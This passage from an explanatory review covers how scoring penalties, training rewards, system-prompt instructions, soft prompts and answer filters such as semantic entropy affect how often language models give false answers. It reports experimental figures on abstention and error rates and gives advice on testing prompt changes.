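Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, each model received the bare question (a "closed rubric") and, separately, the question with a stated penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the whole experiment cost $2,778.56. The closed-rubric condition needed only one run because the same answers could be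 rescored at every penalty.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, which was to ask each question twice and replace the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagreed. For GPT-5 (the code specifies GPT-5.2), accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while the score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other figures in this table follow from those four:

| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Single answer | Abstains if two answers disagree |
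|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 42% |
| Wrong (derived) | 44% | 14% |
| Abstained (derived) | 7% | 44% |
| Score, no penalty | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Score, penalty 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Score, penalty 3 (derived) | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Score, penalty 9 (derived) | −3.47 | −0.84 |

The check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably welcome that, but a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject it. A penalty of about a quarter of a point per wrong answer is enough to make the check worthwhile.

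But the check wasn't enough for high-stakes use. About 75% of the answers that passed it were right, so the system only broke even at a penalty of 3 and scored much worse than a model that never answers at a penalty of 9.

According to Moon, with the penalty stated, all four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored below a model that always abstains. At the 90% threshold, this means that fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right. A model that judged its chances correctly and followed the rule would, on average, score at least as well as one that always abstains, so these models were overconfident, applied the rule inconsistently, or both.

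SimpleQA's faulty questions, about 3% of the set, may have contributed slightly. Because of them, the grader might accept only about 89% of answers when 92% are right, which would push the score below zero with a penalty of 9. Scoring with a high penalty therefore requires a more reliable answer key than measuring plain accuracy does.

### Whether models apply a stated threshold

Moon tested this on small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). There were four families, with three versions of each from successive stages of training. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

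| | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect. Raising the threshold had almost no effect, and without the line it made the models abstain slightly less. The models were also sometimes inconsistent, declining a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

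The models might have failed to follow the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed them their own answers, each with a stated probability of being correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better here (0.46 and 0.31), but their abstention rates on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 percentage points between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

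These are small models, so the results may not carry over to the best ones. One 32-billion-parameter model did beat constant abstention at the 75% threshold, and the four models in the *Nature* experiment also responded to the threshold, but too weakly. Moon's results still rule out the common practice of treating a high abstention rate as evidence that a model has understood the scoring rule.

Larger commercial models have done badly on other kinds of questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them that the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

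Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models to state their confidence. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found little change in how often models abstained, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then discarded, themselves, any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini's score, for instance, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

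None of the ten models scored as high as zero, the score for never answering. Applying the threshold outside the models corrected their decisions about whether to answer, but not their confidence. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on these questions, far above its accuracy.

### Putting the penalty into training

If models guess because guessing pays, a penalty during training should change their behaviour more than a sentence in the prompt does. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. They trained several copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The scores in the last two columns are derived from their results:

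| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −14 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 31 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 60 | 38 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only one per 100 questions. A penalty of 10 removed three-quarters of the wrong answers but led the model to abstain on about a third of the questions. These results are direct evidence for the incentive argument, although they come from mathematics problems, not recalled facts. Mohamadi and colleagues saw the same trade-off on medical questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

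Training can make a model abstain too often. On a set of logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers abstained on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, as open rubrics require. It adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly, and did worse than separate models trained for one penalty each.

Moon had similar trouble with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a lower threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. After training on four thresholds, the model mostly answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. Even then, when asked to keep its reply to a few words, it answered 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold.

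### Costs that nobody states

An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution to a stated penalty. It doesn't measure how cautious the model will be when no penalty is stated, as when someone asks a chatbot about a drug dose. *I-CALM* (2026) moves the idea from testing to use by stating payoffs in the prompt of an unmodified model, though the developer must still choose them. In Moon's account of the results, the reward for abstaining affected the models' decisions far more than the penalty for errors did.

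A single penalty also doesn't reflect how much the harm from errors varies. Suppose half of a system's questions are trivia, for which a penalty of 1 is about right, and half are medical, for which 9 is better. The average penalty is 5, which gives a threshold of 83%. The system would then withhold a trivia answer that was 70% likely to be right, even though it would be worth giving. It would also give a medical answer that was 85% likely to be right, which it should withhold. Separate thresholds avoid both mistakes, but they require the system to identify which kind of question it has received.

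OpenAI's preprint concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but considers this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It accepts thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", as long as the question states them. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test whether a model can adapt to a stated threshold, but it doesn't help a hospital or a bank decide which threshold to use.

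The preprint's simple categories also don't reflect how serious an error is. An answer that is off by a day gets the same penalty as one that is off by a century, and a partial answer such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't clearly fit any category.

A more serious objection is that a threshold works only as well as the model estimates its chance of being correct. OpenAI replies that recognising one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This is a fair point about questions that a model clearly can't answer, and it fits MiniCPM5-1B, the very small model that declines nearly every AA-Omniscience question. But most errors in these experiments came from questions on which a model had a plausible answer, and the models estimated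 their chances poorly on those questions.

### Whether leaderboards have changed

OpenAI's September 2025 preprint reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but abstaining might still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now counts not hallucinating on AA-Omniscience (weighted at 5%) as well as accuracy (10%). This is close to what the preprint proposed, since a prominent general ranking now penalizes errors, although the questions still don't state a penalty.

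Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 AA-Omniscience questions. If it answered one more question instead of abstaining, a right answer would raise its index by about 0.09 points and a wrong one would lower it by about 0.12. A developer trying to raise the index therefore has an incentive to make the model answer only when it has at least a 58% chance of being right, a stricter threshold than the net score's 50%.

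Under the same formula, Claude Fable 5.1, with about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones, would gain nothing from answering a question instead of abstaining, even if it were certain of the answer. One more right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract about 0.11 through the conditional rate, because that rate's denominator would shrink. Using the net score for the whole 15% would fix this and give every model the same 50% threshold.

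It is harder to show that leaderboards cause models to guess or abstain. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained far more than Gemini 3 Pro, and it came out after AA-Omniscience had made it visible how often models guess or abstain, which is consistent with leaderboards having an effect. But OpenAI had already replaced o4-mini with a model that scored lower on accuracy and made far fewer errors, when nearly all the main benchmarks rewarded guessing. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce false answers, such as user complaints, and accuracy-based rankings don't always outweigh them.

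## Reducing false answers through the system prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can still affect how readily it guesses by rewriting its system prompt. Changing the prompt to reduce false statements is one kind of prompt hardening, a term that also covers defences against malicious instructions.

A system prompt can affect how readily a model answers, what form its answers take and which sources it relies on. The only facts it can add are those the developer writes into it. If a model never learned when a minor painter was born, the best a general instruction can do is make it abstain on that question while still answering questions it can answer correctly.

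Sometimes an instruction makes a model answer less without making its answers any more reliable. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, added a sentence to the end of each question: "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer". These are some of the results for two small models, without and then with the sentence:

| Model and question set | Wrong | Abstained | Right | Error rate on attempts (derived) |
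|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical research | 67.3% → 47.3% | 10.7% → 37.3% | 22.0% → 15.3% | 75.4% → 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search queries | 52.0% → 48.0% | 3.0% → 6.3% | 45.0% → 45.7% | 53.6% → 51.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, medical research | 62.0% → 66.7% | 9.0% → 6.7% | 29.0% → 26.7% | 68.1% → 71.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, common misconceptions | 67.7% → 69.6% | 1.4% → 7.4% | 30.9% → 23.0% | 68.7% → 75.1% |

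When told that it could abstain, Llama gave 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 medical questions. But about three-quarters of the answers it gave were wrong with or without that sentence, so it did no better than if it had withheld answers at random. Gemma abstained slightly less on the medical questions when given the sentence. On the misconception questions, it gave about eight fewer right answers per 100 and slightly more wrong ones.

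Siddiqui and colleagues used pretrained versions of these models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions as chatbots are. This probably explains some of the erratic results. A chatbot is likely to respond more predictably, but a developer should still check that the error rate on attempts falls, not only the wrong-answer share.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

The most common advice is to tell the model that it may abstain. Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* gives the example of an adviser reviewing a report on a company takeover. If the report lacks the necessary information, the model should reply "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." Anthropic says this technique can "drastically reduce false information" but gives no figures. An older Anthropic guide, *Minimizing hallucinations*, calls such permission a "way out" and illustrates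 it with a question about the capital of Burkina Faso.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction of this kind on three OpenAI models, all long out of date, using 50 handmade questions. Ten questions came with enough text to answer them. On the other 40, the right response was to abstain, because the text was missing or irrelevant, covered the right topic without giving the answer, or contained two conflicting sources. Ten of these 40 also included pressure to answer confidently.

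Hintsanen compared the instruction with a gate, a program that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate checks whether the model gives the same answer three times, whether the answer survives a rewording of the question, and how many of its words appear in the supplied text. Each check gives a score from 0 to 1, and the gate blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. A composite version used the instruction and the gate together. The hallucination rates were:

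| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither method was enough by itself. That is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the gate only reduced its errors from three to two. For the other two models, the instruction had already removed every error, and adding the gate brought the total to about 22 model calls per question.

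The gate did worst when the sources disagreed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked one source and repeated its answer so consistently that the gate let through 70% of these answers. The instruction caught all of them, presumably because it led the models to consider whether the evidence was good enough.

But 50 questions are too few to show that the instruction eliminates errors. A model with a true hallucination rate of about 6% would have roughly a one in 20 chance of making no errors on them. The rate of needless abstention is even less certain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each abstained on one of the ten answerable questions, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

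Hintsanen also tested the models on 100 questions with no supplied text. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. This test measures instruction-following more than reliability, because even correct answers counted as hallucinations. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers for each model, so in this form it would be useless for a closed-book system.

Some developers also state a confidence threshold, such as answering only when at least 75% sure. This makes the rule more precise, but in the experiments with stated penalties described earlier, leading models adjusted too little and small ones barely adjusted at all. A developer who needs a particular threshold shouldn't rely on the model to apply it.

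### A fixed form for abstaining

A fixed phrase or label makes abstentions easy to count and lets other software act on them, for example by passing the question to a person. Anthropic's example prompts include set phrases such as "No relevant quotes found."

The label itself can change how often a model abstains, as it did when Moon offered small models "I abstain" as a reply. Developers should therefore test the label as a separate instruction.

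Requiring a fixed word for abstentions can distort a comparison. In Hintsanen's 100-question test, a response counted as an abstention only if it began with "abstain". Models that weren't instructed to use that word had no reason to, so if one of them had replied "I don't know", the test would have recorded a hallucination. The reported baseline of 100% hallucination may therefore be too high. A fairer comparison would use a grader that recognises abstentions in any wording.

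### Answering only from supplied text

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents and give the model relevant passages along with the question. Anthropic suggests telling the model to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge. This changes the standard for a right answer from what is true to what the documents support.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, respond when the documents are wrong. The models answered each of 1,000 questions with different sets of five passages. Sometimes all five came from sources containing the answer, and sometimes none of them contained it. For 532 of the questions, the models also got a misleading set, in which a program had changed the answer in one passage to something plausible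 but false and the other four passages didn't contain the answer.

For example, one question asked who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". The original passage named Tami Lynn, and the altered one named Anne Archer. These are the average shares of questions that the models answered under three prompts:

| Prompt | Good passages | No answer in the passages | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 91.7% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
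| Also abstain if they don't contain enough information | 79.3% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Also reason about this before deciding | 78.5% | 0.0% | 37.8% |

The instruction to abstain worked almost perfectly when the answer was missing. When the passage was misleading, the models still answered more than 40% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, answering 74.3% of the questions with misleading passages in one of the two question sets, whether or not it was asked to reason first.

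The instruction tells models to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and a misleading passage does. All three prompts also told the models to use only the passages, which made the system only as reliable as those passages. A model that answered "Anne Archer" was therefore following instructions. Calling this a failure to abstain seems a little harsh, but the user would still receive a false answer.

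Setiawan also had the models answer each question from memory and withheld the passage-based answer if the two conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the models answered only 33.4% of the questions with good passages. Memory was a poor check because the models could answer only 12% of the questions in the misleading set without passages.

Even the simple instruction to abstain removed many right answers. When given good passages, the models withheld 378 answers that they had given without the instruction, and 46% of those had been right. That works out to about 7 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones per 100 questions. The instruction is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 85% as much harm as a right one does good.

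### Quoting before answering

For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 English words), Anthropic recommends asking the model to copy out relevant quotations first, then base its answer only on those. In one example from its guide, the model reviews a privacy policy by extracting numbered quotations and citing them by number in its analysis. In another, the model drafts a press release, looks for a quotation to support each claim, and deletes any claim without one.

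These instructions make answers easier to check, because a simple text search will show whether a quotation appears in the document. Checking whether the quotation supports the claim is harder. In the HalluHard tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search still misreported the source in about a quarter of the claims for which it cited a real source. The guide doesn't report how much quoting first reduces errors, so a developer would have to measure this on their own documents.

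### Questioning false premises

A system prompt may also need to tell the model that it can disagree with the user. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, added one invented medical detail to each of a set of otherwise standard patient cases. GPT-5 accepted the invention or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. A mitigation prompt reduced this to 7.67%, the largest improvement from an instruction in any of these tests of leading commercial models.

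The same group had previously tested six models. Medical Economics (2025) reports that hallucination rates in that study reached 83% without safeguards, and that a one-line caution reduced GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a caution and much better with one. A model's default error rate may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate with a good system prompt.

Every case in the GPT-5 run contained an invented detail, so a model that flagged everything as doubtful would have scored perfectly. In practice, a doctor may enter a real but rare test or disease, and a model that flags too much might dismiss it. Testing for this would require matching cases in which the unusual detail is real.

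Models can also be worse at rejecting a false claim when the user sounds confident. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used *Phare*, a set of tests from the AI testing company Giskard, to present 17 models with false or controversial claims in different tones. Ten were significantly worse at rejecting claims introduced with words like "I firmly believe that" than claims introduced with "Could it be true that", and accuracy fell by as much as 15%. An instruction to question premises therefore needs testing on confidently worded claims as well as hesitant ones.

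OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* addresses the related problem of questions that are ambiguous or lack necessary details. Its suggested wording tells the model to point out the ambiguity and then either ask up to three questions or set out two or three interpretations with their assumptions. It also includes the rule: "Never fabricate exact figures, line numbers, or external references when you are uncertain." This rule is more concrete than a general request for honesty and easier for a grader to check, but it won't prevent errors when the model doesn't recognise that it is uncertain.

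### Instructions to be brief

An instruction unrelated to accuracy can also increase false answers. Le Jeune and colleagues turned satirical articles and misleading posts into serious questions, such as which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. One model answered Italy and described a nonexistent confidential agreement called "Colère".

They asked these questions with neutral system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and with prompts that also asked for a brief answer. Three other models judged each response by majority vote. Of the 17 models tested, 11 were significantly more likely to repeat or accept the misinformation when told to be brief, and performance fell by up to 20%. All three Claude models in the study were affected, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

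*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) explains this by noting that a model needs space to point out a false premise and say what is wrong with it, while an invented answer can be short. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because "That never happened" is short and would have passed the test. Asking for a few words may also suggest to the model that a short factual answer exists.

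All of these models are now out of date, and Le Jeune and colleagues excluded reasoning models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions like "be concise", since the model already writes more concisely by default. That advice is about style, but the change in default is also a good reason to recheck accuracy. A developer who needs short answers could let the model write more when correcting a false premise and test whether this helps.

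### Soft prompts

Before a language model processes text, it converts each word or part of a word into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that a training program adjusts directly, so they need not correspond to any words. The developer places them in front of the user's question and leaves the model unchanged. Soft prompts require access to the model's inner workings, so outside developers can generally use them only with open models.

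Siddiqui and colleagues trained soft prompts to reduce hallucinations. The one for Gemma 3 12B took the place of 40 tokens, and its training involved about 1.16 million adjustable numbers, around 0.009% as many as the model has. Part of the training used questions paired with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. For these, the program tried to minimise:

(1 − μ) × CE(abstention) + μ × CE(right answer) − λ × CE(wrong answer) + β × KL

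CE, or cross-entropy, is high when the model assigns text a low probability. Minimising the formula therefore makes abstentions and right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, and λ sets how strongly wrong answers are penalised. The weight μ rose from 0.4 to 0.9 during Gemma's training, which moved the emphasis from abstaining to answering correctly. KL measures how far the model's output differs from the original model's, and β sets the penalty for that difference.

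A second part of the training used 27,000 trivia questions with correct answers to keep the model from abstaining too much or losing its ability to answer.

Gemma improved modestly. Its wrong answers fell by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points on all five question sets, and its right answers rose by at most 1.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B improved much more on the search queries, where wrong answers fell from 52.0% to 41.3% and right ones rose from 45.0% to 51.7%. On SimpleQA, however, Llama abstained less and its wrong answers rose from 90.7% to 92.0%.

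The soft prompt may have increased right answers without adding knowledge. These were pretrained models, so the vectors may simply have led them to give short answers to questions, which made it easier to use what they had learned in pretraining.

Some of the smaller gains may also be due to chance or selection. Siddiqui and colleagues report choosing the best soft prompt on validation questions, but they used the same fixed sample of test questions for every training configuration. The printed figures don't always fit the stated 500 questions per set. Gemma's original error rate on SimpleQA, 87.20%, is possible with 500 questions, but its rate with the soft prompt, 86.33%, is not. That rate would fit 300 questions, so the two rates may not be based on the same questions.

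### Long conversations and changes of wording

An instruction that works on the first question may work less well on the twentieth. As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model is continuing, and the model's own earlier answers become a larger one. If those answers were all confident, they serve as examples of confident answering.

This explanation is plausible, but the controlled tests above provide little evidence about it. Hintsanen did not test multi-turn conversations, and nearly all of Phare's questions stand alone. HalluHard provides indirect evidence. Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine tended to rise over three turns, even though each question repeated the instruction to cite sources. Repeating an instruction therefore does not guarantee that it will keep working, although it may still be better than stating it only once.

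A developer can measure the effect by asking the same question at the start of one conversation and near the end of a long one. The long conversation should contain varied exchanges before the question, including some where the model made a mistake and some where it abstained.

The exact wording of the instruction may also matter. Hintsanen tested only one version, so the error rate might not stay at zero if the instruction were paraphrased. Le Jeune and colleagues used four neutral templates and four brief ones so that their result would not depend on a single phrase, which is a better way to learn whether a type of instruction works. A developer who will use only one prompt has to test that exact prompt, but trying a few paraphrases is still worthwhile, because the result is fragile if a small change in wording makes a large difference.

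Instructions can also contradict each other. A company might tell its chatbot to abstain when unsure but also to always give customers a definite answer. In Hintsanen's test, the instruction to abstain prevailed on all ten questions that included a demand for a confident answer. But that is a small sample, and the demand was in the question, not in the developer's instructions. Stating which rule takes priority is safer, for example that the model should be definite only when it has enough information.

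### How to test a change

The safest way to improve a prompt is to change one instruction at a time and keep the model version, questions, settings and grader the same. If a developer adds "abstain when unsure" and "be brief" together and the error rate stays the same, one may have cancelled out the other. After testing each change separately, the developer still needs to test the finished prompt, because instructions can interact.

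The test questions should include some that the model can answer, some that it can't, and some with false premises. If the system uses documents, some tests should leave out the relevant document and others should supply a misleading one. Without enough answerable questions, the most cautious prompt will always look best.

The developer should test each prompt on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Suppose the old prompt gives 60 wrong answers to 500 questions and the new one gives 45. If these results came from separate sets of questions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time between equally good prompts. Now suppose the questions are the same, and the new prompt avoids 25 of the old errors and makes 10 new ones. A split at least this uneven would arise only about 2% of the time if the prompts were equally good.

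Comparing the answers in pairs also shows where the improvement comes from. If those 25 errors became right answers, the new prompt probably helped the model use its knowledge or documents better. If they became abstentions, the developer should count how many right answers also became abstentions. Setiawan's count of the 378 lost answers, for example, shows that nearly half of the added caution was misplaced.

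Trying many prompts on the same questions can also make the best one look better than it is. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true wrong-answer share of 10%. On 200 questions, the best of them could easily show a share of about 6% by chance alone. A developer who picks that prompt and reports 6% will probably see a share closer to 10% once people start using it. The effect is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same questions.

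The solution is to divide the questions before starting, using one part to write and compare prompts and keeping the other for a single test of the final choice. If that test leads to further changes, its questions become part of the development set, and the next version needs new ones. Giskard keeps about 6,000 private samples for Phare's hallucination tests, alongside about 2,800 public ones. Private questions also help prevent developers from tuning their models or prompts to the published test.

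The report on the final test should give both coverage and errors for the old and new prompts, because nearly every instruction described here can reduce errors by making the model answer fewer questions. A developer who moves to a new model has to rerun the whole test, since the same instruction can help one model and harm another.

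## Filters that check an answer before it is shown

A post-filter scores each finished answer, usually by estimating how likely it is to be wrong, and compares the score with a threshold the developer has set. Users receive the answers that score low enough. The system blocks the others, corrects them or sends them to a person.

Some filters calculate a score from signs of the model's uncertainty, such as different answers to the same question. Others compare the answer with documents. Either kind can let a wrong answer through or block a correct one.

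### What a filter does to the error rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a filter stops 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Users receive 20 wrong answers and 855 right ones, so 2.3% of the answers they see are wrong (20 / 875). Of the 125 answers the filter stops, 45 (36%) were right.

In general, a filter multiplies the ratio of wrong answers to right ones by a fixed factor:

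(1 − share of wrong answers stopped) / (1 − share of right answers stopped)

Here the factor is 0.2 / 0.95, or 0.21. With a better model that gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, the same filter leaves 2 wrong answers and about 940 right ones, a residual rate of 0.2%. But about 86% of the answers it stops are now right, so the filter looks much worse to anyone reviewing them.

Researchers usually report a single figure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't determine what happens at a particular threshold. A rough conversion is possible, though, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. This table assumes that 10% of answers are wrong and that the filter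 stops 5% of the right ones:

| AUROC | Wrong answers stopped | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 10.0% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.72 | 21% | 8.5% |
| 0.79 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 4.8% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 2.3% |

The filter in the example would need an AUROC of about 0.96, which is higher than almost every result below.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

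A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and some companies let developers see these probabilities. The simplest filter averages their logarithms over the answer and flags the answer if the average is low.

Averaging token probabilities has two weaknesses. The probabilities also reflect the choice of wording, so a model that is certain of the answer may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The average can also hide the one token that determines whether the answer is correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the finance questions in AA-Omniscience, where the correct answer was 15 December 2022 and the model got only the year wrong, giving 2021.

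Knowing which other tokens the model might have chosen at each point helps. On those finance questions, using the three most likely tokens instead of one raised a token-based score's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72. But developers can't always get this information. Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 and received one.

A filter can also ask the model how confident it is. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while three methods that compare repeated answers reached 0.68 to 0.69.

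Another method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True" instead of asking for a number. This was the simple filter that Terven and colleagues used as their baseline. They calibrated it on 500 answers already marked right or wrong, so that its scores would match the chance of being right. Calibration left the AUROC at 0.78, because it didn't change the order of the scores. But the uncalibrated scores were too high, so the filter released answers to 71.0% of TriviaQA questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. Calibration cut these figures to the 20.2% and 23.0% given earlier.

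### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, checks whether a model repeats its claims when asked again. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The model writes a main answer with randomness turned off.
2. It answers the same question several more times with randomness turned on.
3. A program splits the main answer into sentences and compares each one with all the other answers, for example by asking a language model whether they support the sentence.
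4. The program combines the results into a score for each sentence and for the whole answer.

Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "1912" and "It opened in 1912" belong together. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

For example, suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. Six answers give 1912, three give 1921 and one gives 1908. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A threshold of 0.5 would block this answer but pass one with a nine-to-one split, which has an entropy of 0.33.

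The grouping can go wrong. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups, so a correct answer was flagged as a likely confabulation.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues had a model break each biography into claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

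In the original tests, which used older models, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Later results are much weaker. Li and colleagues found averages of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering with four small open models, using five samples per question instead of ten. Pawar and colleagues found values between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven datasets with GPT-5.4.

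### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same answer every time, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes answers differently. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving it in all of ten samples.

Pawar and colleagues found that, among the questions models got wrong, all the sampled answers fell into one group in 39% of cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and in 99% of cases on summaries of invented financial texts.

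The 99% probably overstates the problem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by comparing vectors that represent their meaning, and two answers that differ by one digit can have very similar vectors. A finer measure, which uses the same similarities without sorting answers into groups, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy, so the answers must have varied in ways that the grouping did not capture. But on the AA-Omniscience finance questions the finer measure reached only 0.54, which suggests that the model was repeating its errors there.

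Token probabilities can reveal some repeated errors, because a model may give the same answer ten times while assigning it only moderate probability. But between 21% and 56% of the repeated errors, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than a typical right answer.

Entropy can also be zero when every sample contradicts the answer being checked, so a filter needs to check what the samples agree on as well as whether they agree. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version for single claims, in which a program labels each of 25 sampled responses as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and calculates the entropy of the labels, which would be zero if all 25 contradicted the claim.

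### Self-questioning

A check can also run before the model answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a method that uses only prompts. The model lists the facts it would need to answer the question and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.90, it answers using the facts it has accepted. Otherwise it abstains.

Şenol tested the method on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it reduced the share of wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% and improved reliability for all 11 models. Models using the method answered 87.6% of the questions.

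The method also reduced right answers from 86.9% of questions to 78.7%, losing about two for each wrong answer it avoided. By the measures used in the earlier example, it stopped about 32% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced the wrong-answer share to 11.5%, so more than a third of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The method suits uses where a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good, and where making three model calls per question is practical.

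### Filters trained on past mistakes

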